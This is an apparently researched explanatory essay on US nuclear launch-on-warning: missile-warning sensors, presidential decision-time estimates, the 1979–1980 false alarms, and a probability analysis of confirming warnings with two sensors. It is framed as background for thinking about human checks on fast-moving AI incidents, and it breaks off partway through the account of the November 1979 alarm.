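# Nuclear launch-on-warning false alarms and what they suggest for human checks on fast AI incidents

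## How missile warning works and where the minutes go

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any enemy warhead has exploded. The United States has had this option since the 1970s, and Russia appears to have it too. A missile takes only about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so a leader has minutes to decide whether to launch. The obvious danger is a false alarm. Between 1979 and 1995, warning systems in both countries reported attacks that were not happening, but neither country launched its missiles in response.

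That record interests people who work on artificial intelligence because an AI incident, in which an AI system causes harm or is about to, can also leave a person very little time to check what is happening. How far the comparison holds depends a good deal on what takes up the minutes in the nuclear case.

### Missiles, sensors and silos

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) carries nuclear warheads from a launch site on land to a target on another continent. American ICBMs, called Minutemen, sit in underground silos across the Midwest. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) also carries nuclear warheads, but it can arrive much sooner because the submarine can get close to its target before firing. Blair (2007), a former Minuteman launch officer who became a persistent critic of launch on warning, put the flight times of incoming missiles at 12 to 30 minutes. Nobody can recall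 or disarm either kind of missile after launch. Bombers take hours to arrive, and their crews can turn back.

The first sign of an attack would come from satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once. The current American constellation, the Space-Based Infrared System, began replacing a 1970s generation of satellites in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Its successor is in development. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $3.5 billion for missile warning and tracking from space, and expected another $9.4 billion from a separate spending law.

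Ground radars provide a second check after the satellites. The satellites detect heat and the radars detect reflected radio waves, so a fault in one should not produce the same fault in the other (the military calls this dual phenomenology). *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study of the US launch system, lists five radar sites in the main network, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. Crews use the radar tracks to estimate where a missile came from and where it will land. With a range of about 3,000 miles, the radars could pick up an ICBM roughly ten minutes into its flight, about a third of the way through, though the exact time depends on where it was launched.

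The time pressure comes mostly from the silos. A submarine on patrol is hard to find and a bomber can take off, but a silo cannot move, so an enemy with accurate enough warheads can target it. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental institute that obtains and publishes declassified records, US agencies broadly agreed by 1971 that Soviet missiles would be able to destroy the Minuteman force, and disagreed only about when. The Defense Department expected the threat by the middle of the decade, and the intelligence agencies expected it later. If the missiles are launched before the warheads land, the warheads will hit empty silos, however accurate they are.

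This reasoning has a fairly large gap, which some people pointed out at the time. Losing the silos would not have meant losing the ability to retaliate, because the submarines would have survived and could still have threatened Soviet cities. Even so, officials worried about how a president would behave in a crisis if much of the force looked vulnerable.

### Three terms, one of them slippery

Riding out an attack means absorbing it and then retaliating with whatever survives. Launch on warning means retaliating after an attack is detected but before the first explosion. Some writers use "launch under attack" to mean the same thing as launch on warning, while others use it to mean a later launch.

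The US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" as carrying out the war plan after warning of an attack and before the first impact, which is the same as launch on warning. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, also used the term for a slightly delayed response, in which commanders waited for confirmation of the attack. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) applies it more strictly, to planners in 1960 who would have allowed a strike only after confirmed nuclear detonations.

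Accounts of Soviet practice use "launch under attack" in something like that last sense, to mean launching after the first warheads have exploded while the attack continues. This made technical sense because the Soviet Union had built some of its silos to withstand nearby explosions. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet forces cited by the National Security Archive, estimated that missiles in such silos could launch within two and a half to three minutes of surviving a strike, after a 90-second pause and a 60-second launch cycle. So a Russian writer who says that Moscow planned to launch under attack may mean something that an American reader would consider closer to riding out the attack.

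### From the first radars to the war plan

The idea of launching on warning is older than the equipment for it. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee, argued in a briefing for the president that sensors that could detect Soviet missiles at launch would give the United States time to fire its own missiles before they were destroyed.

The first missile-warning radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, came into service in the early 1960s and gave about fifteen minutes' notice. In 1960 the planning board of the National Security Council had doubted that this would be enough. Missiles could not be recalled, so its members thought it essential to avoid firing them on a false warning, and they preferred bomb alarms that would report actual hits. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961, was more confident on paper. He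 told a senator that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess the warning, convene the president and his advisers, send the order, and launch all the alert bombers and many of the Atlas missiles. Burr is sceptical, with reason, because the first liquid-fuelled missiles could need up to the full fifteen minutes to get ready.

McNamara seems to have disliked the capability he was describing. A witness recalled that he was furious when Air Force General Bernard Schriever used launch on warning to justify a new warning satellite. McNamara said that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

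Minuteman missiles burned solid fuel, which made them faster to launch. In October 1962 the secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that the first twenty, once on normal alert, could all be launched within thirty seconds. In the early 1970s the Defense Support Program, the first working generation of infrared warning satellites, increased the warning time for a Soviet ICBM attack from fifteen minutes to nearly thirty.

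Officials argued throughout these years about whether to launch on warning, and records collected by the National Security Archive show that their emphasis changed more than their views. In 1968, SAC planners decided that launching on warning was the best military answer to a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the silos to stop Minuteman missiles from getting away. But they also called it politically unacceptable. In 1969, a White House analyst, Lawrence Lynn, reported that half of the initial alerts from one over-the-horizon radar system were false, while the coming satellite might produce one false alarm a year. That rate is good for a sensor, but less reassuring as a basis for launching missiles that cannot be recalled.

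Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran of the arms talks, thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, though he allowed that vulnerable silos might force the country to adopt it. Harold Brown, then president of Caltech, argued that it would discourage a Soviet first strike, because Soviet planners would know that the Minuteman missiles might be launched before Soviet warheads arrived. This argument requires only that the United States have the capability and that Moscow be unable to rule out its use, even if no American leader intends to use it. By 1975 Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials were saying more or less that. A team at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, reached a similar conclusion the same year. They wanted the technical means to exist but advised against announcing a policy, and did not think the survival of the silo missiles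 was important enough to justify such a commitment.

Blair recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974, several years before it was a distinct option in the war plan.

Brown became secretary of defense under Jimmy Carter and supported adding the option to the Single Integrated Operational Plan. In a June 1978 study, his own analysts agreed that a credible capability might strengthen deterrence, but they did not accept it as a way of keeping the ICBM force effective. They wrote that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." The option entered the plan on 1 October 1979 under the name launch under attack. It covered only Minuteman missiles at first and expanded during the 1980s to include bombers and submarines.

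Lieutenant Colonel William Odom, on the White House national security staff, wrote a memo that autumn asking for the option to be removed. He objected first that the sensors were "just not good enough" for Washington to know whether an attack on its ICBMs was under way. Second, the option aimed largely at Soviet silos, which would be empty by then, and at some conventional military sites, so the United States would gain little and might provoke a major response. Third, if a larger American strike followed a few minutes later, the blast and radiation from the first salvo would destroy many of the second salvo's incoming warheads, an effect planners call fratricide. The memo probably got no further than Odom's boss.

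Within weeks, a false alarm at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings for North America, partly tested Odom's doubt about the sensors. The satellites and radars helped to show that no attack was under way. This counts in favour of the sensors but does not fully answer Odom, who doubted that they could show a president, in time to act, that real missiles were heading for the silos. Confirming that no missiles are coming is easier. Odom's other two points would hold even with perfect warning.

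### A budget for thirty minutes

The decision window is the missile's flight time minus the time needed for detection, checking, notification and execution. Some of these times are less certain than others.

Satellites detect the launch almost immediately. Ground stations pass the data to NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Command in Omaha (SAC's successor in charge of nuclear forces) and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

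Warning crews have three minutes from the first sensor reports to give a preliminary judgment on whether North America is under attack, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018). They are well practised, because a missile launch somewhere in the world needs checking every day. Three minutes after launch, an ICBM is still about seven minutes from radar coverage, so the first judgment on such an attack has to rest on satellite data and any available intelligence. For warnings to allies and forces overseas, doctrine explicitly accepts possible false warnings in exchange for time to alert people, according to the Nautilus Institute's (2026) summary of a redacted Strategic Command instruction.

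*Reaching the president.* The timing of this step is the least certain. Normally a conference call starts with duty officers and adds more senior people step by step. Former officials told Knight-Boyle that in a massive surprise attack they would expect the president to join straight away. The Pentagon command centre would call the White House Military Office, which would find and connect the president. How long that takes depends on whether the president is at a desk, asleep or in a car. Advisers are even harder to gather. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents during the decade before 2018, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

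The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options and their consequences, in as little as 30 seconds if the threat seems urgent enough. The president has a book of prepared strikes, which was simplified after Carter complained that it was too dense to use in a hurry.

*Choice.* The president picks an option, or does not.

*Transmission.* The command centre checks the president's identity with a code, which takes seconds, and then sends the crews an encrypted order of about 150 characters. Knight-Boyle allows one minute for this, and Blair allows a couple of minutes.

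Minuteman crews need a little over a minute to complete their launch checklist. Blair estimates that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order.

A missile that has just left its silo is still vulnerable to pindown, so the RAND team in 1975 counted the time until Minutemen reached high altitude, and found that this would be about seven minutes after the president's decision. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas allowed much more time, with four minutes to decode messages and transmit the command and eleven more for the crews to receive, authenticate and execute it. The Air Force had set the eleven-minute interval so that no crew would fire before all the others were ready. Blair thought the analysts had used an outdated standard from the late 1960s, and that a launch would take at most three minutes.

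The table combines these figures, in minutes, for a 30-minute flight. The two minutes for reaching the president are a guess. The second column shows the times if the crews take another three minutes to assess the radar data.

| Step | Acting on satellites alone | Waiting for radar |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 |
| First report from the sensor relied on | 0 | 10 |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 |
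| Reaching the president | 2 | 2 |
| Briefing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| From decision to missiles at high altitude | 7 | 7 |
| **Left for the choice** | **17.5** | **7.5** |

Most published estimates are closer to the second column. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command and control gives the president less than ten minutes, as does Knight-Boyle. The Japan Times (2017) reported Blair's figure for an attack by 100 Russian ICBMs as ten minutes at most. Brown's issue brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative cites an upper limit of twelve. But Blair also wrote that presidents have six minutes or less in some high-threat situations, and Burr put Carter's time at three to seven minutes. Lewis's 2016 timeline, *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, leaves "at best 2-3 minutes".

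The same half hour yields estimates of both ten minutes and two, partly because the estimates measure different things. The Congressional Research Service counts the time to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis counts only the time to weigh the options, after deducting the time to establish that an attack is under way and is not a false alarm, and the time to launch. If the briefing takes five minutes instead of thirty seconds, which does not seem excessive for a choice among nuclear strike options, the time in the second column falls from seven and a half minutes to three.

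Estimates also differ on when a launch is complete and how long it takes. If we use Blair's five minutes to empty the silos instead of RAND's seven to reach altitude, the time left in the second column rises to nine and a half minutes, close to the usual ten. With the fifteen minutes that McDonnell Douglas allowed, it drops below zero. Brown subtracts two minutes for firing ICBMs or twelve for firing SLBMs, which leaves 18 to 28 minutes for everything else, although a hidden submarine doesn't need to fire before the enemy's warheads land.

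Waiting for radar takes more time than any other step. A president who acts on the satellites alone has ten more minutes to think but gives up the check most likely to expose a false alarm, so the extra time is not worth much.

All of this assumes that nothing lands before minute 30. The Congressional Research Service argues that the most important deadline is when an attack begins to damage the command system, which might come well before the ICBMs reach the silos.

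### When the missile comes from a submarine

A missile from a submarine close to the American coast might arrive in fifteen minutes. Subtracting the same three minutes for assessment, two to reach the president, half a minute for the briefing and seven for the Minutemen to reach altitude leaves two and a half minutes. Using Blair's figure of five minutes for the launch instead of seven leaves four and a half. If the flight takes twelve minutes, the shortest time in his range, the steps with the seven-minute launch take half a minute too long. None of these cases leaves much time for a second sensor to report, unless it does so almost at once.

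In the 1970s Soviet submarine missiles were not accurate enough to threaten the silos, but they could hit Washington and the command centres. This was arguably worse for American planners, because the silos and their missiles would survive with possibly no one able to order a launch. In a combined attack, the submarine missiles' flight time therefore also limits the time available to respond to the ICBMs, and most of the thirty minutes in the table is lost.

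Pentagon officials analyzed such a case in a mid-1981 report, now in the National Security Archive collection. They assumed that US forces were already on full alert, and estimated that 3.5 minutes would pass between the first missile breaking the surface and attacks on the command system. No combination of systems and procedures was fast enough to assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. They rated the chance of assured execution as "extremely low". By then, launch under attack had been in the war plan for nearly two years.

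The Reagan administration spent heavily on command and communications afterwards, partly to fix this, but the problem remains. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, still identified an attack on national leadership as the most worrisome threat to decision time. It also noted that many nuclear decisions would be less rushed. In the case it considered most likely, an enemy uses a nuclear weapon in a regional war and the president has hours or days to respond. The window of a few minutes applies only to a large attack on the United States itself, which is also the kind of scenario in which a false alarm would be most dangerous.

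### Who can give the order

Only the president can order a US nuclear launch. This policy dates from a 1948 National Security Council paper, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. The president may consult the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the head of Strategic Command, or no one. Knight-Boyle notes that the president can order a launch even if every adviser objects, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order.

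The secretary of defense does not have to give a second approval, contrary to a common belief. Blair says the secretary neither confirms the order nor approves it in any other way. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary might help confirm that the order came from the president, but an officer in the Pentagon command centre could do that instead. Either way, the check covers only the president's identity, and nobody at that stage assesses whether the order is wise.

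Officers have a duty under the law of war to refuse an illegal order, but that duty seems unlikely to prevent a launch within a ten-minute window. Military lawyers have already reviewed the prepared options, and a launch in response to an apparent attack is the case the whole system exists for. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, described to Knight-Boyle the questions he would ask a president who called out of the blue wanting to use nuclear weapons, but that conversation depends on having no deadline.

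The many double checks further down the chain guard against an unauthorized launch rather than a mistaken order. Two officers in each Minuteman crew must turn their keys together. Five crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles, and the votes of any two crews will launch them, even if the other three refuse. The order also goes straight from the Pentagon to the crews, so a general who receives it at the same moment and thinks it is a mistake would almost certainly be too late to stop it.

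Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders extensive advance permission to use nuclear weapons, and the US government withdrew most of that permission at the end of the Cold War. The more recent worry is about machines. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2022 commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. It also cites a policy statement in the defence law for fiscal 2025 that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of positive human action.

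Chambers and colleagues stress that a president can always decline to use nuclear weapons and go on gathering information. Defenders of the prompt option emphasize this too, and argue that having the option does little harm because a president would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. But General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, said that the military had built a process "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack." Blair called this "jamming" the president, and wrote in 2018 that nuclear exercises still did it.

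Both descriptions can be accurate. No rule requires the president to launch, but everyone on the call is working through a checklist that ends in a launch. If the president waits for the radar, half the flight time is gone before the briefing starts.

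## Checking whether a warning is real

Waiting for the radars to check a warning takes about a third of an ICBM's flight time, so the check has to be very useful to justify the delay. Its usefulness depends on how often the first sensor is wrong, how often the second is wrong at the same time, and how likely an attack was before the warning.

Most of the public evidence comes from 1979 and 1980, when a series of false alarms led the Senate Armed Services Committee to send two of its members to investigate the warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes in some detail the procedure for checking warnings and gives the number of times people had used it.

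### Satellites, then radar

The warning system compared each heat source that the satellites detected with signatures recorded from earlier Soviet launches, but many other things in the atmosphere and on the ground looked similar. Less sensitive sensors would pick up fewer of these but might miss a launch, so the military kept the sensitivity high and had people judge which detections were launches.

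Hart and Goldwater expected the warning sensors to detect a combined attack by submarine missiles and ICBMs in a predictable order. Satellites would detect all the launches first. The Pave Paws radars on the east and west coasts would pick up the submarine missiles within minutes. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would pick up the ICBMs several minutes later, and PARCS, a large radar in North Dakota, would detect them only near the end of their flight.

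This order helps show whether a warning is real. On 21 June 1978, a report from PARCS set off a seven-minute emergency call, which ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in the PARCS system. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, thought an attack very unlikely from the start, because PARCS came so late in the sequence that a real attack should already have shown up elsewhere.

How the data travelled also affected how well officers could check a warning. Four command posts assessed warnings: NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon command centre, and that centre's backup at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws sent their data straight to all four. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis, so their officers could compare two separate displays of a submarine attack. But the remaining sensors, including the radars meant to confirm an ICBM attack, reported only to NORAD, which passed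 on the results. The other posts therefore relied on NORAD's computers for radar confirmation of an ICBM attack.

### Three levels of conference call

If the data suggested a threat or were ambiguous, the command posts held a conference call. The lowest-level call, the Missile Display Conference, was among the duty officers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's 1985 article *Defensive Watch*, the Pentagon started this call while NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites, and the director then told everyone whether the launch threatened North America.

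If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, the next step was a Threat Assessment Conference. This added more senior officials, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and its members could order early steps to protect the forces. A Missile Attack Conference brought in the president.

| Conference | Who joined | What it could do | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display, routine | Duty officers | Assess sensor data | 1,544 | 2,159 |
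| Missile Display, possible threat | Duty officers | Decide whether North America was threatened | 78 | 69 |
| Threat Assessment | Senior officers as well | Assess the threat and order protective steps | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack | All senior officials, including the president | Obtain a decision on retaliation | 0 | 0 |

The routine calls rose from about four a day to about twelve, and Hart and Goldwater did not explain why. Each call followed either a real physical detection or a change in how operators had set up the sensors. Soviet missile tests added to the work. Defense Secretary Harold Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that there were 50 to 60 a year, and that duty officers quickly dismissed them because the missiles were generally heading in a harmless direction.

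Only 147 of the Missile Display Conferences in those eighteen months concerned a possible threat to North America. There were four Threat Assessment Conferences, or about one for every 37 of those 147, and no one had ever called a Missile Attack Conference. The process was clearly filtering out warnings, but these figures do not show how well it would have recognised a real attack, since none occurred.

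The count of four is also somewhat uncertain. GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists five Threat Assessment Conferences for the same period because it includes one on 6 June 1980. *The probability of accidental nuclear war* (Marsh, 1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, counts six false alarms from 1978 to 1980. But Odom described the PARCS call in June 1978 as the third Threat Assessment that year, which would make at least seven such calls even on the senators' figures. Hart and Goldwater also reported that NORAD had kept no records of false messages from its own computers and communications equipment before June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen thought such messages might occur two or three times a year.

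### One radar off the coast of Oregon

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon command centre put Odom on a Threat Assessment Conference. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile. The predicted point of impact was 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast.

Later that day, Odom described the call to his boss, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). NORAD kept repeating "we have high confidence in the system", and Odom wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He wrote that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have started another kind of call, a NUCFLASH, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. NUCFLASH calls dealt with accidental, unauthorised or unexplained launches and nuclear explosions.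 *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) describes a secret 1976 US-Soviet agreement on emergency messages that also used the term.

The duty officer and his colleagues considered a NUCFLASH call, but he decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Hart and Goldwater later reported that the radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon had picked up part of a rocket in a low orbit, which was about to fall back to Earth, and had generated a false report of a launch and an impact.

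The safeguard here was an officer who departed from the procedure, at least as Odom understood it, because a piece of evidence was missing. The officer was waiting for another radar rather than a different type of sensor, so this was not quite dual phenomenology. A second radar can repeat the first one's mistake if both are tracking the same piece of debris. Odom's memo does not mention the satellites. Waiting until the predicted impact time has passed is about as conclusive as a check can be, but it rules out launching before the warheads land.

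"High confidence" may have meant less than it sounded. Under procedures from 1977, a medium or high assessment from NORAD would have moved a Threat Assessment directly to a Missile Attack Conference, but that did not happen. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's emergency procedures (1979) have separate headings for "system confidence" and the NORAD commander's "assessed confidence", though the government has redacted what they covered. NORAD was most likely vouching for the equipment, and the radar had detected something real. Odom recalled that a few weeks earlier PARCS had reported another track with high confidence. PARCS was accurate that time too, and it was again tracking a decaying space object.

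Odom took some comfort that the White House switchboard could have connected Brzezinski and the president instantly. But he pointed out that they would have had only the same uncertain data and could not have made a confident decision from it. He offered the episode as background for another memo, apparently the one opposing the launch-under-attack option.

### Real missiles, wrong destination

The alarm of 15 March 1980 was different because the missiles were real. A Soviet submarine crew launched them during a training exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. One launch produced an unusual "threat fan", the range of places where a missile might land, judging by its trajectory so far. The fan can be very wide early in a flight.

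Odom (1980) wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the fan covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The Threat Assessment Conference began at 9:32 p.m. Washington time on 14 March and ended five minutes later, once the crews had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. Odom joined within a minute. He thought the duty officers might have managed without the conference, but that calling it was prudent.

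The sources disagree on some details. Odom mentions two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater mention four. GAO attributes the March alarm to the Mount Hebo radar in one passage but connects that radar with October in its own list, so the March attribution is probably a mistake.

The missile in March was real, so a second type of sensor would not have settled the matter. Satellites and radars could have agreed that it existed, but the crews needed a few more minutes of tracking to know where it was going. GAO thought similar errors could happen again, because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

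### What a second sensor adds

A very reliable sensor can still produce mostly false alarms if the event it is meant to detect is rare enough. If there are on average A real attacks per year, all of which set off an alarm, and F false alarms per year, then the probability that an alarm is real is A / (A + F).

Suppose, for illustration, that there is one real attack per 1,000 years, so A is 0.001, and two severe false alarms a year, so F is 2. The attack rate is a guess, as any such figure must be. The false alarm rate roughly matches the record for 1979 and 1980, excluding the March alarm because it involved real missiles. The probability that an alarm is real is then 0.001 / 2.001, or about 0.05%.

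If a second sensor always detects a real attack, wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 1,000, and makes errors independently of the first, there will be 0.002 confirmed false alarms per year. The probability that a confirmed alarm is real then rises from about 0.05% to 0.001 / 0.003, or about 33%, though two in three confirmed alarms are still false.

But suppose that one false alarm in 50 comes from a fault that misleads both sensors at once. Such common-cause failures, which defeat checks that were supposed to be independent, add 0.04 false confirmations a year, twenty times as many as the independent errors. The probability that a confirmed alarm is real then drops to about 2%.

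The second column repeats the calculation for a crisis, with attacks 100 times as likely.

| Evidence | One attack per 1,000 years | One attack per 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 0.05% | 4.8% |
| Two independent sensors agree | 33% | 98% |
| Two sensors agree, but 1 false alarm in 50 corrupts both | 2.3% | 70% |

Improving the second sensor barely changes the bottom row. Even if that sensor never made an independent error, the peacetime figure would rise only from 2.3% to 2.4%. If shared faults were ten times rarer, corrupting both sensors in one false alarm in 500, the figure would rise to 14%. A third sensor would not help if the same fault could corrupt it too.

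In the crisis column, a confirmed alarm has a 70% chance of being real, assuming that false alarms are as convincing and as frequent as before. They might well be more frequent, since both sides would be moving forces and operators would be quicker to treat an odd signal as serious. If severe false alarms became ten times as frequent, the chance would fall to 19%. An official who took the crisis into account but overlooked the increase in false alarms would be far too confident that an alarm was real.

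We can apply the same method to the October alarm, which the second sensor did not confirm. Suppose that sensor would have missed one real attack in ten. In peacetime, the lack of confirmation lowers the probability of an attack from about one in 2,000 to one in 20,000. In the crisis case, the probability after the lack of confirmation is about one in 200. That is still low, but high enough that the duty officer might have found it harder to decide not to notify Brown and Brzezinski.

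Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a more elaborate version of this calculation in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They used fault trees, which trace the combinations of errors that could lead to a disaster, and treated false alarms as random events with an average rate. They had to estimate the chance of a crisis and the rate of false alarms from public information, so their model relies on much the same limited record.

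In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) drew a more alarming conclusion from NORAD's data. If the superpowers adopted launch on warning, about half of lengthy crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. On the assumptions above, the chance of at least one severe false alarm reaches 50% after about four months, but it takes more than sixteen years to reach 50% for one that both sensors confirm. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether leaders would launch on an unconfirmed alarm.

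### How both checks could fail together

The assumption that one false alarm in 50 corrupts both sensors is hard to test. Satellites and radars do not seem to have both reported nonexistent missiles in any of the four false alarms on GAO's list. That is only slightly reassuring, because even if one in five severe false alarms corrupted both sensors, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing no such case among four.

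A shared fault could also arise outside the sensors. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 came from NORAD's computer and communications equipment, and comparing them with the direct sensor data helped expose them. The other command posts would have had more trouble catching a similar fault affecting the ICBM radar data on their own, because they had no direct feed from those radars.

A false alarm could also coincide with a real missile test. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work appears in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), argued that the false alarms might have turned out worse if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time. If 50 to 60 tests a year, Brown's figure, occur at random times, the chance that one begins during a ten-minute false alarm is about 1 in 1,000, which happens to match the independent error rate in the example.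 The chance of a test that could be mistaken for an attack is probably lower, because most tests don't head in the direction an attack would, though tests can also cluster around exercises.

Satellites and radars can also both correctly detect a missile that people then misinterpret. RAND researchers described events that could produce genuine-seeming signs of a launch on both, such as the spread of ballistic missiles to more countries, or American use of converted ICBMs to carry conventional warheads. Dual phenomenology protects against auroras and falling debris, which are unlikely to look like a missile on both kinds of sensor, but it protects much less against a misunderstood launch.

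### What waiting costs

Launching before confirmation makes sense only if the expected gain exceeds the expected harm. The main gain is the use of silo missiles that a real attack would otherwise destroy, and the harm is starting a nuclear war over a false warning.

With two independent sensors and the peacetime figures, false confirmed alarms outnumber real ones by two to one, so the gain would have to be at least twice the harm for launching to be justified. With the shared fault, it would have to be about 42 times the harm. Both ratios are hard to believe, given that American submarines could retaliate anyway. In the crisis case, the gain needs to be only a fiftieth of the harm with independent sensors, or about two-fifths with the shared fault. The argument for waiting is then less one-sided and depends more on how much one values the silos.

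Waiting also carries a risk that the arithmetic leaves out. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors as well as the command posts. If a radar reports nothing, it may have detected nothing, or it may have been destroyed. Planners have seen grounds for treating a sensor outage during a crisis as a sign of attack. The absence of confirmation, which helped the duty officer in October, would then become a reason for alarm.

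The United States handled uncertain warnings partly by separating the steps that protected its forces from the decision to use them. SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air during the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1980 it kept them on the ground. Brown explained to Carter that the bombers' alert status therefore had to rise on any missile warning, however unlikely the warning might prove to be. In March 1980 SAC's readiness changed at 9:30 p.m., two minutes before the Threat Assessment Conference began, and the president's airborne command post started rolling as the conference opened. Crews could shut the engines down if the alarm proved false, so SAC could start them on much weaker evidence than anyone could accept for launching a missile.

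### What is public about the procedure today

The most detailed recent source is a redacted Strategic Command instruction from September 2011, which the Nautilus Institute summarised. The institute's director, Peter Hayes, notes in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) that newer rules may have replaced it. The instruction still relies on dual phenomenology. Officials rate warning coverage by how much of the possible threat area the infrared and radar systems can observe, with green for at least 75%, yellow for 25% to just under 75%, and red for less than 25%.

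The instruction uses new names for the calls, National Event and National Threat conferences, but its public version does not show how closely these match the three levels of 1980. NORAD's commander still judges whether North America is under attack. The definition of a missile threat covers North America and waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, so the impact predicted in October 1979, 150 miles offshore, would seem to fall outside it.

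According to the instruction, crews can adjust the balance between detecting events and producing false reports, but can never eliminate false reports. Hayes is struck by how often the instruction still requires "unambiguous" information, and he says systems built on that expectation are often misleading, "if not delusional". He also points out that the warning network for forces overseas shares satellites and ground stations with the network that warns the president, so a single fault could affect both.

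Operators in the overseas network normally have to take two separate actions to release a missile report, which guards against sending one by accident. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. This saves time, but it removes a check when people are most likely to believe a false report.

The satellites are also changing. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported that the Space Force had retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026, more than fifty years after the first launch, and was preparing to field a new generation. The new generation's first launch had already slipped to 2026, according to *Space Force’s first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (Albon, 2025). Better satellites should make some false detections rarer, and may track a missile well enough to narrow a threat fan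 sooner.

Crews also have more to look at. Hayes cites figures showing that the crews who operate the satellites from Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado typically detect six to twenty missiles on a quiet shift, but have detected hundreds in a day during recent wars. He found no public figures for how many detections crews now investigate and dismiss, so nobody outside the system can update the 1980 count.

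## False alarms from test data and a faulty chip: 1979 and 1980

The most serious American false alarms of these years began in computers, while the satellites and radars worked normally. In November 1979 NORAD's computers displayed a simulated Soviet attack as a real one, and in May and June 1980 a failing chip added nonexistent missiles to the messages NORAD sent to other command posts. Officers had to decide whether to trust the sensors or the computers that summarised their data, and how much to do in the meantime.

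Such alarms had been fairly rare before, at least by the White House's count. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter there had been seven since 1960, the latest in December 1976. NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them.

### A simulated attack on live screens

In 1979 NORAD was bringing a new computer system, the 427M, into service in its command post under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. GAO counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in the project, and expected it to be five years late. Engineers tested software on the same system that handled live warnings. NORAD officials knew this was a problem and had asked for a separate test computer, but the National Security Archive's records show that they did not get one for lack of funds.

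On 9 November, test data simulating a mass Soviet attack got into the live warning display. The system automatically sent the warning to command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain, as it was designed to do with any warning.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards the main official account, a memo from Harold Brown to Carter. NORAD's display included more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and the National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400. NORAD staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon also had data straight from some of the sensors, and within sixty seconds they noticed that it did not match the display. The infrared satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found no submarine-launched missiles.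 NORAD staff began to see the inconsistencies after about a minute.

The Pentagon duty officer still convened a Threat Assessment Conference, the second of three conference levels, and its members concluded that the attack was not real. They saw no need for a Missile Attack Conference, which would have included President Carter.

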